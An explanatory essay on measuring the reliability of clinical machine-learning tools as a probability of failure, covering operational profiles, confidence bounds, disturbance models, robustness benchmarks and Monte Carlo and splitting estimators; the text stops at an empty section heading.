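# Measuring the reliability of machine learning in healthcare as a probability of failure

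## Reliability as a probability of failure

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past data rather than from rules that someone wrote. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how hospitals run such models, lists uses that range from reading chest X-rays to predicting sepsis and unplanned readmission. Safety engineers often use "reliability" to mean a model's failure probability, which is the chance that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution.

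In an emergency department, a nurse might enter a patient's age, temperature, oxygen saturation and a few blood results into a tool. A model uses them to estimate the probability of severe disease, and the tool uses that probability to recommend admitting the patient or sending them home. (CORONET, for cancer patients with COVID-19, is a real admission tool.) A doctor about to act on the recommendation will want to know how often such recommendations are wrong. The answer depends on which patients are included and what counts as "wrong". The word "reliable" in a brochure or journal article may refer to a different property.

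### Four things that medical writing calls reliability

Reliability can mean agreement between raters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement and Reliability Analysis of Machine Learning Scaling and Wireless Monitoring*, studied a system that grades limb weakness after a stroke from motion sensors. A neurologist and two medical students each tested the patients, and the researchers compared their grades over 144 observations. The researchers measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.275 when all three people graded by hand. It rose to about 0.45 when the students' grades were replaced with the model's grades from the students' sensor recordings, while the neurologist's grades stayed the same.

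Alpha measures agreement rather than error, since two raters can agree and both be mistaken. In the same study, the model's grades matched the neurologist's in 70.8% of observations. If the neurologist's grades are taken as correct, the model's failure rate for those patients was 29.2%.

A second property is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model outputs and the frequencies observed. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that developers make hospitals a "reliability promise", which mainly concerns calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the patients to whom it assigns a 90% probability of severe disease turn out to have it. The evidence Kelly asks for includes the expected calibration error, which summarizes the gap between predicted and observed frequencies and is zero for a perfectly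 calibrated model.

A tool's failure probability covers all its recommendations, so it can differ from the 10% chance of error for a patient rated "90% likely severe". Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, and a perfectly calibrated tool outputs 90% for 200 of them and 20% for the other 800. The tool recommends admission whenever the output is above 50%. It would therefore admit 200 patients, 20 of whom never become severely ill, and send home 800, 160 of whom do. That makes 180 wrong recommendations in 1,000, a failure probability of 18%.

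A much cruder tool that outputs 34% for every patient would also be perfectly calibrated, since 340 of the 1,000 patients become severely ill. It would send all 1,000 patients home and be wrong about those 340, so its failure probability would be 34%. Calibration is still useful, because a doctor can treat a prediction of 90% differently from one of 55%, but it does not determine how often the recommendation is wrong.

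Engineers also use "reliability" to mean steady performance under stated conditions. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reliable system as one that does its intended job without failure over a specified period, and proposes applying measures such as the mean time between failures to AI. Its main concern is drift, in which the data a model meets in use gradually come to differ from its training data, and performance can fall quickly. Khattak and colleagues therefore include in their scheme a component that monitors for drift and issues an alert. However, a tool can perform steadily and still have a high error rate, for example if it gives the wrong recommendation to 18% of patients every month.

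In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) acknowledge that they use "reliability" in two senses. The loose sense covers whatever makes a system trustworthy, and the strict sense is the probability that the system does not fail within a given time. Only the strict sense leads to a figure for the admission tool, although time is the wrong unit for it.

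### From reactor shutdown to hospital admission

The best way to express a failure probability depends on how people use the system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the main options. For a system that continuously controls something dangerous, a rate of failures per hour makes sense. For a telephone switch, the share of time in which it is available matters more. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor has to act only when something goes wrong in another system. Its natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not do its job on an occasion when it has to act, regardless of how long it waits between those occasions.

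An admission tool is more like the shutdown system than the telephone switch. Each patient is one demand, and the tool either gives the right recommendation or does not.

Strigini and Littlewood argue that a probability of failure makes sense even for software that always handles the same input in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which inputs it gets wrong or which inputs will arrive next. Unlike a metal part, which may break today or last another year, a program that mishandles a particular input will mishandle it every time. The same is true of a trained model that always turns the same measurements into the same output. Even with a complete list of the patient records on which the tool fails, we would not know how often such patients arrive.

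So the figure needs a description of the patients who arrive. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, developed a systematic way to produce such a description for software in general. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes the operational profile as a numerical characterization of how a system will be used. Slides by Musa (1999) show part of the profile for a telephone product, with probabilities of 0.18 for an answered voice call without a pager, 0.17 for the same kind of call unanswered, and 0.15 for a fax call. For the admission tool, the operational profile is the probability distribution of the patient records it will process in use.

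Strigini and Littlewood cite Musa's estimate that compiling a profile takes from one person-week to one person-year, with about two person-months for an average project of ten developers.

A failure probability therefore applies to a tool in a particular setting, and another hospital cannot assume it will be the same there. For example, Strigini and Littlewood observe that the usage profiles of operating systems differ dramatically from one user to another, and that the reliability users experience differs with them, even though the software is the same.

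### The definition, worked for three groups of patients

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt the probability of failure on demand to classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. They call the result the *probability of misclassification per random input*, or pmi, and write it as λ:

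λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx, taken over every possible input x

Here x is one complete input, such as one patient's record. The indicator I(x) equals 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 if it does not. The operational profile Op(x) gives more weight to inputs that occur more often. The integral adds up the weight of every input that the model misclassifies. If inputs were drawn independently from the profile indefinitely, the proportion misclassified would converge to λ.

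The independence assumption may not hold in a hospital, because patients who arrive during an outbreak may resemble one another far more than patients picked at random from a whole year. The indicator also requires each record to have one right answer. When two patients with identical measurements have different outcomes, the evaluator has to add information to the record or replace the 0 or 1 with the probability of being wrong on that record.

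When the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum. For example, if patients fall into three groups, each group's failure probability is the total probability of the records in it that the tool gets wrong, divided by the group's share of all patients. The pmi is the sum of these failure probabilities, each multiplied by its group's share. The table shows this calculation for an invented tool at two invented hospitals.

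| Patient group | Failure probability in the group | Share of patients, hospital A | Contribution to pmi, A | Share of patients, hospital B | Contribution to pmi, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements near normal | 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Measurements moderately abnormal | 8% | 25% | 2.0% | 35% | 2.8% |
| On a treatment that distorts blood counts | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| All patients (pmi) | | 100% | 4.9% | 100% | 11.1% |

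For any given group, the same tool performs equally well at both hospitals, yet its overall pmi at hospital B is more than twice that at hospital A. A developer who tested it on equal numbers from the three groups would report a pmi of 13.3%, which is not the pmi at either hospital. This mistake is realistic because, as Dong and colleagues point out, developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model will perform well on every category, and such data do not follow the operational profile.

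A doctor at hospital A who knows only the 4.9% figure also couldn't tell that the tool fails on 30% of patients in the smallest group. That group makes up 5% of patients but accounts for almost a third of the failures.

### Point estimates, intervals and upper bounds

The table gives the failure probabilities, but in practice a hospital has to estimate them from cases where it can check the recommendation against the right answer. Suppose it draws 1,000 patients at random from its operational profile and finds 49 wrong recommendations. The usual point estimate, a single best value without its uncertainty, is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, here 4.9%. A hospital that found 490 failures in 10,000 cases would report the same figure from ten times as many cases. A test with no failures would give a point estimate of zero, which hardly anyone would believe.

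A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an estimated failure probability. By the standard approximation, 49 failures in 1,000 cases give a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 6.2%, while 490 in 10,000 give one from about 4.5% to 5.3%. The 95% means that if the hospital repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true failure probability. The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If the 1,000 patients came from the wrong population, the interval can be narrow and still be far from the true probability.

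Someone deciding whether to use the tool on patients cares mostly about the upper end of the interval, and can use an upper confidence bound. The procedure for computing a 95% bound gives a value below the true failure probability in at most 5% of repetitions. In Strigini and Littlewood's exact method for counted failures, the bound is the failure probability at which a result as good as the observed one, 49 failures or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. Dong and colleagues approximate the 95% bound by adding 1.645 standard deviations to the point estimate, where the standard deviation is roughly how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. This gives about 6.0% for the smaller test and 5.3% for the larger one. Strigini and Littlewood consider such a bound more useful than a point estimate. That seems right for a safety decision, because the bound comes down only when the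 tool does well on enough cases.

### Why not ask for perfection?

Hospitals cannot get a tool that is never wrong, though they might reasonably prefer one to a tool with a well-measured error rate. Dong and colleagues trained seven classifiers on simple artificial data and standard image collections, and every one misclassified some of its test inputs, with error rates from 0.8% to 16.3%. Admission decisions are harder in one respect, because a few measurements do not determine what will happen to a patient. Strigini and Littlewood hold that even for conventional software, no one can be certain before use that it will meet a reliability target, and that a project can only gain more confidence by spending more.

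A count of defects does not measure the probability of failure. Strigini and Littlewood cite field data in which about 30% of the faults found would each have caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer could remove many such faults and barely change the probability of failure. A fault's contribution to that probability depends on how much of the operational profile it affects.

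People accept some risk whenever they use a tool, and the acceptable amount varies, as in Strigini and Littlewood's comparison of race cars and family cars. In medicine the existing risk can be high. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine would often reduce the danger because surgery by humans is itself known to be prone to failure. A hospital can use a probability of failure to compare such a machine with a surgeon, whereas a standard of perfection would rule the machine out.

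The comparison must also account for the number of patients. Suppose an admission tool has a pmi of 0.1% and a hospital uses it for 5,000 patients a year. It will give an average of about five wrong recommendations a year, and the chance of a year without any is below 1%. Whether five is tolerable depends on what happens to those five patients and on how many wrong decisions the doctors would have made without the tool.

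## What counts as a failure, and which disturbances are counted

The pmi covers a tool's errors over all the patients it will be used on. A doctor deciding about one patient may want to know how much the recommendation depends on the exact numbers in that patient's record. If the nurse had drawn the blood an hour later, or the laboratory had used another machine, the numbers would have been slightly different, and the tool might have recommended something else. The local failure probability measures this sensitivity as the chance of a failure when small random changes alter one patient's input.

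The figure has no meaning until an evaluator has fixed three ingredients. These are the input x, which is the patient's record; a disturbance model, which is the stated distribution of small changes δ to that record; and a failure event, which is the rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. Then:

p(x) = Pr[the output for x + δ is a failure], with δ drawn at random from the disturbance model

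Suppose a tool recommends admission when a single blood marker reaches 100, and discharge otherwise. One patient's recorded value is 95, and measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the value, or 4.75. The recommendation changes if the error is +5 or more, which is 1.05 standard deviations. If discharge is the right decision for this patient, the local failure probability is the probability of such an error, 14.6%.

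### Changed outputs and wrong outputs

Suppose the same patient becomes severely ill two days later, so admission was the right decision. The tool's output at 95 was wrong, and an error that pushes the value past 100 corrects it. For the same patient, tool and disturbance model, the probability of failure is 14.6% if a failure means a changed output and 85.4% if it means a wrong one.

Researchers use both meanings. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, Zhao (2025) defines robustness as the probability that a model's output stays the same under a random disturbance. By that definition, a tool that recommends discharge for every patient is perfectly robust, because its output never changes. Dong and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that labels every image "dog". They conclude that evidence of robustness supports a claim about reliability only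 if the evaluator compares the outputs with the true labels.

Robustness to the true label is called astuteness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier astute at an input if it gives the correct label to every point within a set distance of that input. Dong and colleagues turn this into a probability, the share of disturbed inputs that receive the correct label. One minus that share is the local failure probability when a wrong output counts as the failure.

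Counting changed outputs is practical because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A hospital could compute the chance of a change while the patient is still in the emergency department, and use a high value to warn the doctor that the case is borderline. It could compute the chance of a wrong output only after learning what happened to the patient. However, a claim about reliability should be based on wrong outputs.

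### The worst case and the typical case

Most research on robustness does not use probabilities. Worst-case robustness is a yes-or-no property, which holds when no disturbance up to a given size changes the output. With a limit of 10%, the one-marker tool is not robust for a patient at 95, whose value could become 104.5, but it is robust for a patient at 60, whose value could rise only to 66. Zhao lists two related measures. One is the largest distance within which no disturbance changes the output, which is just under 5 for the patient at 95. The other is the greatest loss (a numerical score of how bad the prediction is) that a disturbance within the limit can cause.

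Worst-case robustness is the right property to test when someone may choose the disturbance on purpose. A clinic that earned more from admissions could enter 101 instead of 95, however rarely random error produces such a change. A proof of worst-case robustness also holds for every distribution of errors within the size limit, so a developer who has to give a hard guarantee doesn't need to defend a particular distribution.

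One reason to measure failure as a probability is that blood analyser errors are not designed to mislead a tool. Zhao considers worst-case tests often unnecessary for models that work in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Dong and colleagues add that a yes-or-no result is uninformative once a single failing disturbance is found, since a tool that fails on one disturbance in a million gets the same result as one that fails on half of them.

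Any tool that admits some patients and discharges others has a boundary between the two groups. Patients close enough to that boundary will always fail a worst-case test, however good the tool is. Worst-case robustness for every patient is therefore possible only if no patients fall near the boundary, which depends on the patients as much as on the tool.

### Identical records with different outcomes

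The claim seems to hold for many image collections. Yang and colleagues call a set of data r-separated if inputs with different true labels lie at least 2r apart. In four standard collections, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest distance was 0.737 on a scale from 0 to 1, while researchers typically test disturbances of up to 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the smallest distance was 0.212, and researchers typically test disturbances of up to 0.031.

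(Dong and colleagues report that r is usually three to seven times the typical disturbance. In Yang and colleagues' measurements that range describes the full distance, 2r, so r is half as large. The margin is still comfortable for images.)

An evaluator who disturbs an input needs to know the right answer for the disturbed version, which nobody has ever observed. If the data are r-separated, each input is at least 2r from every other class. After a disturbance smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so it seems safe to keep the original label. Yang and colleagues use the same fact to prove that r-separation makes a perfect classifier possible in principle, by assigning each input to the nearest class. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) states that a classifier cannot be highly astute unless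 the positive and negative examples are separated.

Clinical data can fail this test because two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. The distance between their records is then zero, so the estimated r is zero and no disturbance is small enough to count. Such pairs become more likely as the data set grows, especially if the tool uses few variables and the laboratory rounds its results.

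Yang and colleagues found a mild version of the problem in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, which contained a duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. They set aside three of the 73,257 examples, and separation held for the rest. This was reasonable because a photographed digit has one right answer, so one of the conflicting labels was a mistake. In the clinical case both labels are correct, so deleting the two patients would remove uncertainty that the doctor faces.

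One reply is to redefine the label, so that a guideline or a panel of experts determines which recommendation was right given the information in the record, whatever happened later. Identical records would then get identical labels, if the panel was consistent. But guidelines often use thresholds, which give different labels to patients who are almost the same. If the threshold for admission is 100 and the laboratory reports whole numbers, patients at 99 and 100 have different labels, and r can be no more than half a unit. The figure would also measure agreement with the guideline, which is a weaker claim than being right about who becomes ill.

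Developers can also prune the training data. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes a defence that removes examples until no two with opposite labels are too close together. Pruning may help a developer train a more robust model, but it is a bad way to prepare test data because it removes the borderline patients on whom the tool is most likely to fail.

As with the pmi, an evaluator can replace the single right label with the probability of each label given the record, which is how the same paper defines astuteness. If 30% of patients with the same record become severely ill, a tool that sends them all home, and keeps doing so under small disturbances, scores 70% on that record. No tool that sees only this record can do better. An evaluator who uses this definition should report the 30% separately, because reducing it requires a more informative test, not a better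 model.

The simplest reply is to attach the label to the patient rather than to each possible record, and I think this is also the best reply for measurement error.

A second blood sample from the same person may show different values, but the person's illness and eventual outcome are the same. In *Everything is Varied*, Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022) model this by representing each patient as a distribution of possible test results with a single label. The distributions of patients with different labels can overlap. Evaluators still need something like r-separation when they want to label whole regions of the input space, including regions where they have no patients. Dong and colleagues label regions in this way and count any region with conflicting labels as failing entirely, which is cautious but could greatly inflate the estimated probability of failure if many regions are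 mixed.

### Where the errors in a clinical record come from

Attaching the label to the patient works only if the disturbance model excludes changes that would alter the right decision. Day-to-day fluctuation in a marker counts as a disturbance, but a rise caused by the patient's deterioration does not, because it is new information that the tool should respond to.

Campagner and colleagues divide the harmless variation in blood tests into three parts. Pre-analytical variation comes from how the patient prepared, including fasting, exercise and medication, and from how staff transported and stored the sample. Analytical variation comes from the measurement itself, and has a random component, which differs each time the same instrument repeats a test, and a systematic component, or bias, which makes one instrument read consistently higher than another. Biological variation is the natural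 fluctuation of a person's values around their own average.

To measure these, researchers take samples from the same people over time and test each sample at least twice. Differences between tests of the same sample show the analytical variation, and the remaining variation within a person is biological. The total random variation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two. If a marker's analytical variation is 3% and its biological variation is 4%, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5%, the figure used for the patient at 95.

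Such variation can have a large effect on a computer's output. Campagner and colleagues cite a 1997 report by Spodick and Bishop, in which computer interpretations of heart tracings recorded one minute apart differed grossly in 4 of 10 cases. In their own experiment, they simulated variation in the routine blood tests of 1,422 emergency patients at a hospital in Milan, using a separate amount for each test. They conclude that this variation severely affects common models for diagnosing COVID-19. They treated the errors in different tests as independent, which they acknowledge may be a strong assumption.

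A cruder disturbance model treats every value within a tolerance as acceptable. In *Predicting Disease Progress with Imprecise Lab Test Results*, Wang, Lin and Su (2021) used ranges of plus or minus 10% around the thyroid test results of 2,460 patients in Shanghai. Their model predicted the patients' results two years ahead and labelled them normal or abnormal. The same group had earlier found that small imprecision in the inputs could spread the predictions widely enough to change a patient's label. Training on values from across the range made the predictions steadier.

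The choice between these models changes the answer a good deal. The table uses the earlier example of the patient with a value of 95 and the threshold of 100.

| Disturbance model | Probability of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian error, standard deviation 4.75 | 14.6% |
| Uniform error with the same standard deviation (about ±8.2) | 19.6% |
| Uniform error of ±10% (±9.5) | 23.7% |
| Upward bias of 5%, plus the Gaussian error | about 48% |

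The first two rows have the same spread and differ only in shape. The bias in the last row raises the failure probability the most, because it moves the expected reading to 99.75, just short of the threshold. Repeating the test does not remove the bias. Averaging four independent samples would cut the Gaussian failure probability from 14.6% to about 1.8%, but would cut the biased one only from 48% to about 46%. The bias also affects everyone the machine tests, so the hospital would see a run of wrong admissions among patients just below the threshold.

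The recorded value of 95, on which the errors are centred, already contains an error, so the patient's true average is uncertain. If the evaluator wants the probability that a second sample would reach 100, and has no other information about the patient, both samples' errors count. The standard deviation then rises to about 6.7 and the probability to about 23%.

Typing mistakes and missing entries need a different kind of model, because they are rare and can be very large. Suppose that one entry in 200 has an extra zero. This raises the failure probability for the patient at 95 only from 14.6% to about 15.0%. For a patient at 60, a Gaussian error of 5% will practically never bring the measured value to 100, so typing mistakes account for nearly all of the 0.5% failure probability. An evaluator who modelled only laboratory noise would report that the tool never fails on such patients. For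 missing entries, the disturbance model has to include how often each entry is absent and what the tool puts in its place.

For medical images, the disturbances include sensor noise, blur and differences between imaging machines. They may depend on the image, for example when noise is stronger in dark areas or blur increases with movement. For a tool that reads clinical notes, the disturbances include rewording of the notes.

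Hospitals can differ both in the disturbances that affect a model and in their patients. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a model trained to detect lymphoma in dogs on samples from a referral centre and then used in rural practices. The rural practices have different imaging equipment, which belongs in the disturbance model, and a different prevalence of lymphoma, which belongs in the operational profile. An evaluator who tests both changes together will not know which one caused a fall in performance.

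*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* distinguishes eight kinds of robustness, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training data, and data from new settings. A local failure probability for laboratory noise covers only part of robustness to altered inputs. A developer who reports this figure as "robustness" without naming the disturbance model may lead readers to assume it covers more than it does.

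### Why one radius suits clinical variables badly

Researchers who test image classifiers usually apply the same limit, or radius, to the change in every pixel, which makes sense because all pixels measure the same kind of quantity. A patient's record can contain different kinds, such as an age in years, a temperature in degrees, a blood count and a yes-or-no entry for recent chemotherapy. Developers often rescale such variables so that each has a standard deviation of 1 across patients, but a single radius in the rescaled units may still not suit all of them.

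Suppose the radius is 0.2. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the test changes a patient's age by up to four years, even though the hospital knows the date of birth. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the test changes them by at most 0.16 °C, which may be less than the thermometer's error. The rescaling depends on how much patients differ from each other, which need not be related to the error in measuring one patient.

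A single radius suits the yes-or-no entry least. Coded as 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, the entry can change by no more than 0.1. The test would therefore include a patient who has had one-tenth of a course of chemotherapy, but never the realistic mistake of ticking the wrong box. A single radius also doesn't account for which errors occur together. A diluted sample, for example, would lower several blood results at once.

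A better disturbance model gives each variable its own errors, as Campagner and colleagues do for blood tests, and leaves unchanged any variable that the hospital records without error. This takes more work and requires data on those errors. Repositories of biological variation mostly describe healthy people, whereas the patients assessed by an admission tool are ill. Campagner and colleagues had to estimate biological variation in COVID-19 patients from repeated tests in a companion study, and they note that such information is usually unavailable.

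### When nobody knows the distribution

If the distribution of errors is unknown, an evaluator can look for the least favourable one among those that seem plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. The evaluator specifies a set of admissible distributions, all confined to a given radius, and the measure is the lowest probability of a correct output under any of them. "Non-parametric" means that the definition does not restrict the evaluator to one family of distributions, such as the Gaussian.

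The evaluator cannot try every distribution of disturbances, so the evaluator searches for one that causes many errors. A small neural network controls a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and an optimization procedure adjusts the mixture until its random disturbances make the classifier err as often as possible. The classifier stays fixed. The evaluator then draws disturbances from the finished mixture, applies them to new images that the classifier originally got right, and counts the errors.

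When ResNet18, a common network, classified CIFAR-10 images, random disturbances of up to about 6% of the brightness range caused errors 2.8% of the time if they were uniform and 4.7% of the time if they were Gaussian. Disturbances from the learned mixture caused errors 23.7% of the time, so an evaluator who assumed uniform noise would have reported a failure probability about one-eighth as high. AutoAttack, a standard set of worst-case attacks, found a disturbance that fooled the classifier for every image, so a worst-case test would have rejected the model completely.

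The result depends heavily on which distributions are admissible. If the set contains every distribution within the radius, the worst one puts all its probability on a disturbance that causes an error, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness. Outside knowledge can rule out such a distribution. For the patient at 95, if we know only that the measurement error is within ±10%, the worst distribution always adds at least 5, and the failure probability is 100%. If the laboratory can show that its measurement errors are symmetric around zero, at most half of them can be upward, so the failure probability cannot exceed 50%.

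The search can also miss the worst distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that letting the disturbances depend on the image cannot lower the worst-case error rate. In their experiment, however, the search found an error rate of 26.8% with disturbances that ignored the image, 15.8% with disturbances that depended on it, and 35.1% with disturbances that depended only on the true label. At least one of these searches evidently missed the worst case. The result is therefore better read as a failure probability that some plausible distribution can produce than as an upper limit on all of them. The experiments also used only everyday images, so they do not show how the method performs on clinical records.

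### What the PRBench benchmark compares

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 ways of training a model to withstand disturbances. The benchmark covers 229 trained models across seven image collections and ten network designs. It records each model's ordinary accuracy, worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and training time, as well as the gap between its robustness on training images and on new ones.

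Some of the methods add random noise to the training images. Others use adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging disturbance of each training image and the model learns from the disturbed images. Adversarial training is designed to improve worst-case robustness, but in most cases it improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness. It usually reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

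Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues calculate probabilistic robustness only over images that the model classified correctly before the disturbance, because they see no merit in being consistently wrong. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but a hospital would also want to count the patients whom the tool got wrong from the start. The table includes these initial errors for three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise and assuming that images classified wrongly at first stay wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's figures.

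| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Errors among initially correct images, noise up to 0.03 | Errors among initially correct images, noise up to 0.12 | Errors among all images, noise up to 0.03 | Errors among all images, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 7.4% | 55.4% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

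Among images that the model gets right without noise, adversarial training gives the lowest error rate at both noise levels. Among all images, it gives the highest error rate of the three when the noise is small, because it gets so many undisturbed images wrong, and the lowest when the noise is large. A hospital with accurate instruments could therefore reasonably choose a different model from one with poor instruments.

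The benchmark also reports how many inputs have a local failure probability below a chosen limit, which an average can hide. At the smaller noise level, the standard model's local failure probability averages 2.4% over the images it first classified correctly. About 90% of those images have a local failure probability of 1% or less, but about 5% have one above 10%.

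## Estimating the failure probability around one patient

When a tool compares one marker with one threshold, the evaluator can calculate the local failure probability directly from the normal distribution. Most clinical models combine many inputs, so the evaluator has to run the model on disturbed copies of the patient's record and count how often it fails. Rare failures take far more runs to measure than common ones, and most of the methods below are designed to reduce the number of runs needed.

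### Simple Monte Carlo

In simple Monte Carlo, the evaluator draws N disturbances at random from the disturbance model, runs the tool on each disturbed record, and uses the share of runs that fail as the point estimate of the failure probability.

The relative error is the standard deviation of this estimate divided by the true probability p. It is the square root of the relative variance given by Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*:

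relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

For the patient at 95, whose failure probability was 14.6%, about 585 runs give a relative error of 10%. If p were 0.00001, the same relative error would require N = (1 − 0.00001) / (0.00001 × 0.1²), or about ten million runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as a reason to look for other methods.

About 100 of those ten million runs would fail. When failures are rare, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so the evaluator needs about 100 failures for an error of 10% and 400 for 5%, however rare the failures are. After only 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of having seen no failures, which makes the estimate zero. If the evaluator computes the variance from the spread of the observed results, as Dong and colleagues do, the variance is also zero, and the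 tool looks certain never to fail.

How long ten million runs take depends on the model. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran a small network with six inputs ten billion times in about three minutes. At that speed, ten million runs take about a fifth of a second. An image classifier with about two million parameters took an hour for five million runs, so ten million would take two hours per image.

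A tool that uses a dozen measurements is much closer to the small network. Simple Monte Carlo is a sensible first choice for such a tool, even if the tool's failures are quite rare. The method works with any model and any disturbance model that the evaluator can sample from, and its error is easy to state.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

For slower models or rarer failures, Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates several fairly large probabilities and multiplies them together. Physicists devised the basic idea in the 1950s to study how particles pass through matter, and structural engineers call a version of it subset simulation.

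The method needs a score s that measures how close a disturbed input is to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues take the highest output for any other class and subtract the output for the original class. The score is negative while the original class has the highest output, and becomes zero or positive when another class matches or exceeds it. Failure here means a changed prediction. To count wrong predictions instead, the evaluator would use the true class in place of the original one. For the one-marker tool, the score can be the measured value minus 100.

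The algorithm then sets a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An input can only fail if its score has passed every level, so:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

If a patient's recorded marker is 82.4, with the same 5% Gaussian error as before, the standard deviation is 4.12. The probability of an error large enough to bring the value to 100 is almost exactly 0.00001. If each level keeps the top tenth of the samples, the algorithm needs five levels, because 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

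| Level | Marker value | Score | Share that gets there from the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7 | −12.3 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 92.0 | −8.0 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 95.2 | −4.8 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 97.8 | −2.2 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0.00001 |

The evaluator doesn't know these values in advance, so the algorithm finds them as it goes along. With 1,000 samples, it works as follows:

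1. It draws 1,000 disturbed inputs from the disturbance model and computes their scores.
2. It sets the first level at the score of the 100th-highest sample and discards the samples below it.
3. It draws 1,000 times, with replacement, from the 100 survivors. This restores the number of samples, but many are duplicates.
4. It moves each copy by a random walk. Each move proposes a small random change, and the algorithm rejects the change if it would take the score below the level. It also rejects some moves towards less likely disturbances, so that the samples still follow the disturbance model within the region above the level.
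5. It computes the new scores, sets the next level, and repeats the process until a level reaches zero. The last factor is the share of samples that fail.

Cérou and Guyader note that, for a given number of levels, the estimate varies least when the levels are spaced so that every conditional probability is the same. They prove that, with many samples, the adaptive version is as precise as one whose levels were placed ideally in advance.

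If no disturbance can make the model fail, the levels keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues add a stopping rule for this case. The running estimate can only fall, so once it is below a chosen minimum, P_min, the algorithm stops and returns a failure probability of zero. If P_min is one in a million and each level keeps a tenth of the samples, the algorithm stops at the seventh level.

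The algorithm returns zero when the estimate falls below P_min, so the model may still fail on some inputs. A positive estimate means that the algorithm has found at least one input on which the model fails, and the evaluator can inspect that input.

### Counting the random-walk moves

Comparisons between splitting and simple Monte Carlo can leave out the model runs that the random walk requires. Wang and colleagues estimate that splitting needs roughly 100,000 samples when p is 0.00001, from five levels of 20,000 samples each. This counts one model run per sample at each level. In Webb and colleagues' version, every move of every sample requires a model run, so the total is about N × M × K runs, where N is the number of samples per level, M is the number of moves each sample makes per level, and K is the number of levels.

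Their main settings were 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves. With five levels, that makes 50 million model runs, five times as many as simple Monte Carlo needs for a 10% relative error. The evaluator could skip the last 10 million, which only refresh the failing examples. The estimate's relative error would be about 7% at best, which simple Monte Carlo could match with about 22 million runs.

The next table compares the two methods at a relative error of 10%, assuming that the moves make the samples practically independent. The squared relative error of splitting is then about 9K/N.

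| Failure probability | Runs, simple Monte Carlo | Runs, splitting with 100 moves | Runs, splitting with 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 810,000 | 8.1 million |
| 0.00001 | 10 million | 2.3 million | 22.5 million |
| 0.0000000001 | 1 trillion | 9 million | 90 million |

Splitting is a waste of effort when one disturbance in a thousand causes a failure, but it makes an otherwise impossible calculation feasible when only one in ten billion does. For failure rates between these, whether to use splitting depends on how many moves the samples need. The evaluator can check whether a given number of moves is enough only by increasing it and seeing whether the estimate changes.

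### What Webb and colleagues found

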